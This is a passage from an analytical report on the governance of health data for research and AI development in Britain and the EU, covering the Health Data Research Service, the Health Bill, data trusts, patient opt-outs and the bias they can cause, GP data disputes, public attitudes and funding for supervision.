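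HDRS is already funding projects. The December announcement introduced 11 that will share £7.2 million, alongside 43 projects to improve the underlying technology. One, led by University College London, will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records. Another, led by Leeds Teaching Hospitals, will combine tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic information. HDRS says researchers will work in secure environments and access will still need "appropriate approvals", but the announcement doesn't explain who will give them.

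The main uncertainty in judging HDRS as a supervisor is whether it would simply pass applications to the organisations that control the data now or gradually take over their decisions. A single entry point with standard approvals would help supervision by making it harder for projects to bypass the Advisory Group for Data, as the Foresight consortium did, provided that HDRS closed other routes to the data.

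medConfidential thinks HDRS could work well but doubts that it will. In medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good*, the campaign group makes three main demands:

- HDRS should not use the data of anyone who has opted out of research.
- One public register should list every use of the data, including uses by HDR UK and the regional secure data environments, with a spreadsheet published each month.
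- Researchers should work only in environments that are safe in practice. HDRS should close most of the regional ones, which medConfidential fears will weaken their rules under financial pressure.

The register seems the easiest of these to justify. A complete register would have let doctors object to Foresight earlier, and it wouldn't require HDRS to refuse any research.

medConfidential also expects the health department to decide which data HDRS must process, including whether to respect opt-outs. If so, HDRS could refuse an individual researcher but not a ministerial policy. The group has since added in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* that HDRS has funding for only five years. A body that needs ministers to renew its budget may be reluctant to obstruct a project they like.

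### Moving NHS data into a minister's department

Until 2023 a separate body, NHS Digital, held national health data. It then merged with NHS England, which both holds the data and runs the health service. The Health Bill, which Parliament is still considering, would abolish NHS England and transfer its data functions to the health secretary. Civil servants in the Department of Health and Social Care would run the data systems on the minister's behalf.

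The health secretary now directs NHS England to set up data collections, as happened with GP data during the pandemic. Under the bill, the health secretary could set them up directly. A minister who promised patients a limit on how researchers use their data would then also be responsible for keeping that promise.

According to a government fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), three of NHS England's duties would not pass to the minister:

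| NHS England's duty now | The government's reason for dropping it |
|---|---|
| Take account of the health secretary's guidance on data | Ministers don't need a duty to follow their own guidance |
| Assess the quality of the information it collects from time to time and publish the results | The minister can do this under existing powers |
| Report each year on how well it has carried out its data functions | Parliament can question the minister directly |

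Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026), a briefing from a British health think tank, explains that the guidance requires NHS England to minimise conflicts of interest, follow rigorous access procedures and consult advisory groups. The first change is significant because, although the department could keep the Advisory Group for Data after the bill passes, this guidance would no longer require it to consult anyone.

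Dropping the quality assessment could matter to AI developers, who would lose a regular public account of errors and gaps in the national data. A minister might still publish one, but may be less willing when the results are embarrassing.

The government says the strict rules on access and security will stay the same and the department will continue NHS England's approach. Many legal protections would also remain. Nuffield Trust lists the GDPR, the duty of confidentiality and Health Research Authority approval for research, as well as the national opt-out, which is a policy rather than a law.

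Putting a minister in charge has some advantages. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of NHS England, and ministers can act quickly, as when the government asked UK Biobank to close its platform. NHS England isn't fully independent either, since the health secretary can already direct it. But questions in Parliament are a poor substitute for regular reporting, because MPs have to know a project exists before they can ask about it.

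The bigger concern is that the government would hold the national records, own the company that offers researchers access to them, and promote the life sciences industry that wants to use them. An official in a minister's department might have found it harder to pause Foresight, which two cabinet ministers had publicly supported.

The bill would also let the health secretary require GPs, care homes and others to supply data for a single patient record, with fines for those who refuse. The record is meant for patients' care, but the House of Lords Library says researchers could use it where existing law allows. GP practices could therefore have even less control over the next national dataset than they had over the pandemic collection. Nuffield Trust suggests MPs consider a public interest test for sharing data, or restore the duty to report to Parliament. The test would be the stronger safeguard,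 especially if someone outside the department applied it.

These details come from the version of the bill that the government published in May, and Parliament may have changed some of them. The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) gives 7 and 8 September as the dates for the final stages in the House of Commons. *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control* (Collis, 2026) said the bill would resume in the House of Lords on 13 October. By 26 October, the Health Foundation had published another briefing for the detailed committee stage there. It was still a bill on 1 December, when PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) called for patients' rights to be written into it.

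### Data trusts, a neutral agency and an international regulator

People use the term "data trust" for very different arrangements, so a data trust may be less independent than it sounds. In a legal trust, trustees manage property for other people and must put those people's interests first. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, applied this idea to data in 2020 and defined a data trust as providing "independent, fiduciary stewardship". A British review of AI in 2017 had used the same term for a repeatable set of agreements between organisations, with no separate institution.

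Paprica, Sutherland and colleagues (2020), in *Essential requirements for establishing and operating data trusts*, tried to get past the argument about names. They report on a six-hour meeting in Toronto at which 19 people from 15 Canadian organisations and data projects discussed what every data trust needs. The result was a list of 12 minimum requirements:

- legal authority to collect, hold and share the data
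- a stated purpose, transparent activities, an accountable governing body, and rules that can adapt
- clear procedures for handling data, regularly updated safeguards, and a continuing process for managing risks
- training for every user, and an agreement that allows monitoring and sets consequences for breaking the rules
- early and continuing contact with the public, and direct contact with groups that a project particularly affects

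The list is sensible, but it doesn't require independence. One lead organisation can control the trust, and the partners can appoint themselves to the governing body. Cosmos, with its elected council and its penalties for misuse, would meet several of the requirements, though it might fall short on contact with the public. Paprica and colleagues suggest UK Biobank's penalties as a suitable model for health data, but those penalties didn't prevent the listings in 2026.

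A trust in the stricter legal sense would be more promising for patients. If Ruth Adler were a beneficiary, the trustees would have to consider her interests before the hospital's or the developer's, and she might be able to go to court if they didn't. But beneficiaries disagree about how much to share. A patient with a rare cancer may want the trustees to share as much as possible, while another patient in the same database may want them to share nothing.

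In 2021, after public opposition stopped an English plan to collect GP records, *How AI advances can enable medical research without sharing personal data* called for an "independent, neutral and transparent agency" to mediate between organisations that hold data. The agency would supervise technical standards and help organisations analyse data together without exchanging records or models. The article, by Peumans, Verachtert and Wuyts, appeared on the World Economic Forum's website but gives their own views.

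The three work at IMEC, a Belgian research centre that develops this kind of technology, and they expect it to resolve the conflict between privacy and research. As with federated learning, someone would still have to decide whether a project is worth doing. The agency's two jobs, connecting organisations and excluding those that behave badly, would also conflict. It would look more successful the more organisations it connected, so it might hesitate to exclude any.

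Armoundas and Loscalzo would go further and create an international body to set global policies on health AI and put the Declaration of Helsinki into practice. The proposal takes up only one sentence of their conclusion, so the answers to the five questions are mostly missing:

| | Canadian minimum for a data trust | Neutral agency | International regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The partners can decide | Not specified | Not specified |
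| What does it oversee? | Use of the trust's data | Technical standards and joint analysis | Global policies on health AI |
| Do its decisions bind? | Yes, on users who sign an agreement | Not specified | Only if countries agree |
| Does it act after access? | Yes, by monitoring users | Not specified | It would monitor regulation, not individual projects |
| Who can appeal? | No appeal required | Not specified | Not specified |

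Their own survey of national policies shows how hard it would be to give such a regulator any power. They note that the United Nations can't make binding rules on health AI for its member states, and that its 2024 resolution on AI only encourages countries to act. They also describe an American government that is removing AI rules while the EU adds them. Even within the EU, which has binding laws and a shared court, countries have kept control of their own ethics review.

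The revised Declaration may be more useful as a standard for national bodies. As Armoundas and Loscalzo summarise it, ethics committees should be independent, have enough resources, include members of the public, and be able to monitor and suspend research. When a project crosses borders, committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country should approve it. A government could write these requirements into its own law without waiting for other countries.

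### Supervision that continues after approval

Inoue and Viberg Johansson propose "continuous governance", which means that supervision lasts for as long as anyone is using the data. It wouldn't need a new body. Existing database operators and data access bodies would get more powers over approved users:

- requiring reports on how they use the data
- inspecting logs of their activity
- controlling which results leave a secure environment
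- reviewing higher-risk uses more closely
- suspending access during an investigation

Funders and regulators would ask for a plan covering later uses of the data before they supported or approved a project. Operators would publish who is using the data and why. Inoue and Viberg Johansson cite Sweden's biobank law as an example of rules that extend beyond approval. The law combines ethics approval for research on identifiable samples with conditions on how the samples are transferred, how they are analysed and what happens to them after the study.

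They use the UK Biobank listings to make their case, and rightly say that better vetting alone could not have prevented the listings. But UK Biobank already had several of these powers. It lacked control over what leaves the platform, and that control would probably have made the most difference. Another reporting requirement might have achieved very little.

The proposal also leaves most of these powers with the organisation that runs the database. UK Biobank can suspend a careless university, but it is much less likely to penalise itself. Inoue and Viberg Johansson mention third-party audits, which could help if the auditors reported to a regulator or the public as well as to the operator. They also warn that stronger supervision should not give governments disproportionate access to data. This is a good reason to keep auditors separate from the health ministry too.

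Smaller hospitals may not be able to afford constant monitoring, so Inoue and Viberg Johansson recommend shared systems. Trained models are harder to control. An operator can suspend a developer's access to the records, but by then the developer may have used them to train a kidney alarm and installed it in 40 hospitals. The operator could have the alarm withdrawn only if the law or the original agreement allowed it, so it would need to settle that question before releasing the model.

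## Can patients refuse, and who pays for supervision?

Health databases in Britain have lost records because patients opted out, because doctors stopped sending them, and because nobody paid for the work. By July 2026, 5.69% of patients in England had opted out of research and planning, according to the House of Lords Library. That May, the British Medical Association had urged GPs to stop sharing data for these purposes. But in at least one database, lack of money leaves a much bigger gap than opt-outs do. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government service that supplies GP records to researchers, must cover its costs from fees, which can support at most 35% of the UK population. A minister gave that figure in an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026).

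### What can a patient refuse?

English patients have two opt-outs. The national one covers most research and planning across the health service. The other stops a GP practice from sharing a patient's records for those purposes, but NHS Kent and Medway explains that it covers only data the GP holds. A patient who has chosen one may still be in a dataset to which only the other applies, such as the pandemic collection behind Foresight.

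Many people don't know whether they have opted out, or that they can. *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (Understanding Patient Data, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults in which 27% thought they had opted out and 36% didn't know they could. The national opt-out rate was then 5.62%. The GP opt-out rate was 3.3% in March 2025, according to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). Even if nobody had registered both opt-outs, the two rates would add up to only about 9%, a third of the 27% who thought they had opted out.

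The EU's opt-out will apply to most health data from March 2029. Patients won't need to give a reason, and they can change their minds. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, confirm that it covers AI training, but it has several limits:

- It isn't retroactive. If Ruth Adler were French and opted out the day after the Dublin company got its permit, the company could keep using her scans until the permit expired, which could take ten years.
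- It applies only where someone can identify her in the dataset. A hospital that no longer needs to identify its patients doesn't have to keep extra information just to find her.
- It stops at the border. Opting out in France wouldn't affect her records in Spain.
- It covers only the new EU system. Cancer registries can continue under their own laws, and hospitals can still make their own lawful deals with companies.

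The European Union also lets each country make exceptions for public health bodies and organisations working for public authorities. These organisations must need the data for specified public purposes or for research of important public interest, and have no other timely way to get equivalent data. The Dublin company couldn't use such an exception for its own product.

In the United States, Adler has no general right to keep her de-identified record out of a training set, though her hospital could let her opt out.

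Some systems limit patients' ability to refuse so that the data stay complete. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* cites the cancer registry in Saxony, Germany. Doctors must report every case, and a patient's objection restricts only the use of directly identifiable data.

### How opt-outs distort a dataset

If patients opted out at random, researchers would simply have fewer records. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) imagine a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a 22% rise in a rare cancer. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out, and to 71% if 20% do.

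Uneven opt-outs can be more harmful because they can create patterns in the data that don't exist in the population. Suppose that in a population of one million, 10% of people have anxiety and 1% have kidney disease, and the two conditions are unrelated. Five percent of people with neither condition opt out, compared with 20% of those with one or both, perhaps because their records contain more that they want to keep private.

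| | People | Opt out | Remain in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Anxiety only | 99,000 | 19,800 | 79,200 |
| Kidney disease only | 9,000 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| Neither | 891,000 | 44,550 | 846,450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 66,350 | 933,650 |

In the remaining data, 800 of the 80,000 people with anxiety have kidney disease (1.00%), compared with 7,200 of the 853,650 without anxiety (0.84%). Kidney disease therefore looks 19% more common in people with anxiety, and a model could learn to use anxiety as a warning sign. Kidney disease also looks 14% rarer overall than it is. This happens even though only 6.6% of people opted out, not far above the English rate.

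The false link depends on what share of people with both conditions opt out. If about 33% of them opted out instead of 20%, the link would disappear, but kidney disease would still look rarer than it is. Researchers can't easily tell which case applies because they can't see the missing records.

The differences researchers can measure look less alarming. Tazare and colleagues found that by the end of June 2021, 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men had opted out. That lowers women's share of the data from 49.9% to 49.6%, which hardly matters. Local rates varied more, from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear relationship to deprivation.

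medConfidential argues that opt-outs have no material effect on research, and says that predictions of disaster for England's cancer registry proved wrong. The campaign group is right that the evidence of serious damage is thin. But the published figures don't show opt-outs by diagnosis, which is where a difference could do the most harm to a medical model. Developers can at least report the local rate, as *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* does for an AI dataset of eye patients from London, where about 7.0% of people had opted out.

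### Two failed GP databases

The health service has twice tried to build a general national database that included GP records, and suspended the plan both times after public opposition. The first attempt, care.data, led to the first widespread use of opt-outs, in 2014. medConfidential counted about 1.46 million patients with a GP opt-out by 2016, and 1.23 million with the forerunner of the national opt-out.

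The government launched the second, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, on 12 May 2021 and gave patients until 23 June to opt out. An MP complained in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2021) that few people knew about the plan. The MP had joined campaigners and a doctors' group in threatening legal action, which forced a two-month delay.

Between 31 May and 30 June, 1,339,862 people registered a national opt-out, raising the rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. Many may have chosen the less useful opt-out. medConfidential says the GP opt-out was the one that would have affected the new database, but NHS England clearly signposted only the national one. The GP opt-out rate rose by only about a quarter.

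The increase has lasted, and the opt-outs from that one month are equivalent to more than a third of today's total. The national rate was 5.40% in January 2024 and has risen slightly since. A longer consultation might not have satisfied everyone, but it would have done much less harm than losing those records.

### Why did GPs withhold data in 2026?

The BMA's action in May 2026 began as a dispute about work and pay. The government had imposed a new contract on GPs in England that 99% of nearly 17,000 BMA members had rejected in a referendum. The GPs' main remaining objection was to unlimited demand for same-day urgent care, according to the BMA's *GPs in England say progress made, but Government offer insufficient* (2026). The union urged practices to sign no new voluntary data-sharing agreements and to consider ending existing ones for research or planning. It didn't ask them to stop sharing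 data for patients' care.

The BMA was using the data to put pressure on the government. According to the union's own account, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026), it wanted to show how much the government and local health boards rely on GP records. It threatened to escalate unless the government gave way on the contract, but did not make better data protection a condition.

The union also had genuine privacy concerns. It said many existing agreements might be extracting data unlawfully, and it had objected to Foresight a year earlier. Ali, a trainee GP, raises similar concerns without mentioning the contract. She cites a claim by the campaign group Medact that analysts at some local health boards had been told to load GP data onto a platform built by Palantir without practices' explicit consent.

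Data sharing and GPs' pay call for different responses. If a data-sharing agreement is unlawful, a practice should end it whatever the government offers on pay. If it is lawful and supports useful research, a better contract for GPs doesn't make it any safer for patients. Linking the two issues makes it harder for patients to know whether a GP is protecting their records or using them to negotiate a better contract.

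By December the dispute was mostly about money. *GPs to escalate fight against Labour cuts* (2026), a report in the Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper, describes plans for new action by 7 January and a demand for £50 more per patient per year, but doesn't mention data sharing. It is unclear how many practices stopped sharing. An average practice has roughly 10,000 patients, so about 130 practices could withhold as many records as the 2021 opt-outs did.

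### What do patients accept from companies?

In Understanding Patient Data's May survey, 89% of respondents were comfortable with the use of their own health data, but 49% said it depended on the situation. Support was lower when the survey named a partner or a purpose:

| The NHS working with, or using data for | Support |
|---|---|
| Research organisations | 47% |
| Universities | 46% |
| Charities | 44% |
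| Drug companies | 42% |
| Technology companies | 35% |
| Developing AI and digital tools | 35% |

The other respondents weren't necessarily opposed, since some may have had no opinion. A July 2026 YouGov survey of 2,097 adults for the campaign group Eko found much stronger opposition. In that survey, 76% said it was unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patients' medical data for the NHS, according to Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026). The question was narrower, and Eko campaigns on the issue. The health department and NHS England co-fund Understanding Patient Data (Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025)).

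Of the 31% of survey respondents who remembered news about UK Biobank, 43% said it had made them more supportive of using patient data, and 24% said it hadn't. News of records for sale seems unlikely to increase support, so people may have been giving their general opinion. News about Palantir had a clearer effect on what people said they would do. Of those who remembered it, 41% said they were more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they weren't.

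Understanding Patient Data also concludes that people who opt out tend to be engaged and cautious rather than hostile. But most respondents who said they had opted out probably hadn't, so the survey provides little evidence about those who had.

### Who pays for the checks?

Britain relies heavily on public and charitable money. According to Lagerstedt, besides the £600 million for the Health Data Research Service, the government plans up to £1.024 billion for UK Biobank, Genomics England and Our Future Health, another volunteer study. These sums are mainly for expanding and connecting data, and it isn't clear how much will pay for supervision. Checks need a permanent budget because staff must inspect files for as long as researchers use the data. UK Biobank's estimate of 80 full-time checkers suggests this could be expensive.

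The EU will let health data access bodies charge users. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available, and countries may offer discounts to groups such as university researchers and very small companies. A hospital can recover the cost of preparing its records. Access bodies can charge for assessing an application whether they grant or refuse it, so this income doesn't depend on approving projects.

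However, the costs listed in the regulation are for handling applications and preparing data. They don't clearly include investigating a company two years later, so governments will probably have to pay for much of the enforcement. Otherwise, the bodies could have enough money to issue permits but too little to check how the data is used afterwards.

Fees can also limit the data. The minister said the Clinical Practice Research Datalink aims for a representative sample instead of full coverage. A representative sample is enough for many studies, but a database covering 35% of the population would miss about two-thirds of the cases of a disease that affects one person in 50,000.

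When a company funds its own pool of patient records, as Epic does with Cosmos, hospitals and taxpayers avoid much of the cost, but the company also decides how much to spend on supervising itself.

### Should hospitals and patients share the profits?

The case for sharing is that a developer can't build the product without records that patients and hospital staff created. Sharing may also help keep patients' support. In 2020 research by Understanding Patient Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, participants cared less about who got the data than about whether the arrangement was fair, including who benefited.

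*A New National Purpose*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Kakkad, Mökander and colleagues (2024), proposes a National Data Trust that would give the public a return through access fees and cheaper, quicker treatments.

Payments to individual patients would usually be tiny. If a company earned £20 million a year from a model trained on 5 million patients' records and paid out 10% of it, each patient would get 40p, and somebody would have to keep a link between names and records to pay them. Divided equally among 50 hospitals, the same money would be £40,000 each, enough to pay staff to check some charts. A hospital might do better to negotiate free use of the finished tool.

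Profit sharing also gives hospitals a reason to approve projects they should refuse. That is a good argument for letting someone else decide, as the EU system does. The EU's cost-based fees don't give hospitals a share of profits, but a hospital that deals directly with a company could still negotiate one.

High prices would also favor the largest companies, which could most easily afford them. Shadbolt, in *Could data save the NHS?*, wants broad access to well-governed data so that large technology firms aren't the only ones to gain from it. A share of later profits would be easier for a university or small company to pay than a large upfront fee, but hospitals would get nothing from the many models that never reach patients.

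### Does stricter supervision slow useful research?

Researchers have good reason to complain about delay. Cathie Sudlow told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in April 2026 that people sometimes wait months or years for British health data, give up, or never apply. She has decades of experience, but she also runs a new national study that will depend on such data. She did not say how many projects were abandoned, so nobody can calculate from her testimony how many discoveries the delays have prevented.

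Sudlow blamed incompatible computer systems, complicated laws, and chains of decision-makers in which one refusal can stop a whole study. In such chains, the number of reviewers matters more than how strict each one is. If projects needed permission from five organisations, and each independently approved 90% of requests, only 59% of projects would get all five approvals. A single reviewer that approved 80% would be stricter than any of the five but would let more projects through. If each review took two months and the organisations worked one after another, the five reviews would also take ten months instead of two.

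A country could make its supervision both stricter and faster by combining reviews, but there would then be no second reviewer to catch mistakes. Finland's central authority, Findata, has a median decision time of 82 days, which suggests that central review need not take years. The EU will also give public health bodies a faster route, with decisions in two months, or three if necessary.

Weak supervision can cause long delays too. An earlier review of Foresight, or an output check at UK Biobank, would probably have taken much less time than the stoppages that followed.

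The British government plans to move decisions about GP data from individual practices to national and regional bodies by the end of 2027, according to Lagerstedt. This should shorten the chain of decision-makers, but it would take decisions away from the people patients trust most. In a 2023 Health Foundation survey of 7,100 people, cited by Understanding Patient Data, 69% trusted their GP practice with their data and 34% trusted the national government.

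Sudlow suggests that the Health Data Research Service measure the time between applying for data and starting to work with it. Publishing how many applicants gave up, and why, would also help. The reasons matter, since weaker ethics review wouldn't help a project that stopped because two computer systems couldn't exchange records.
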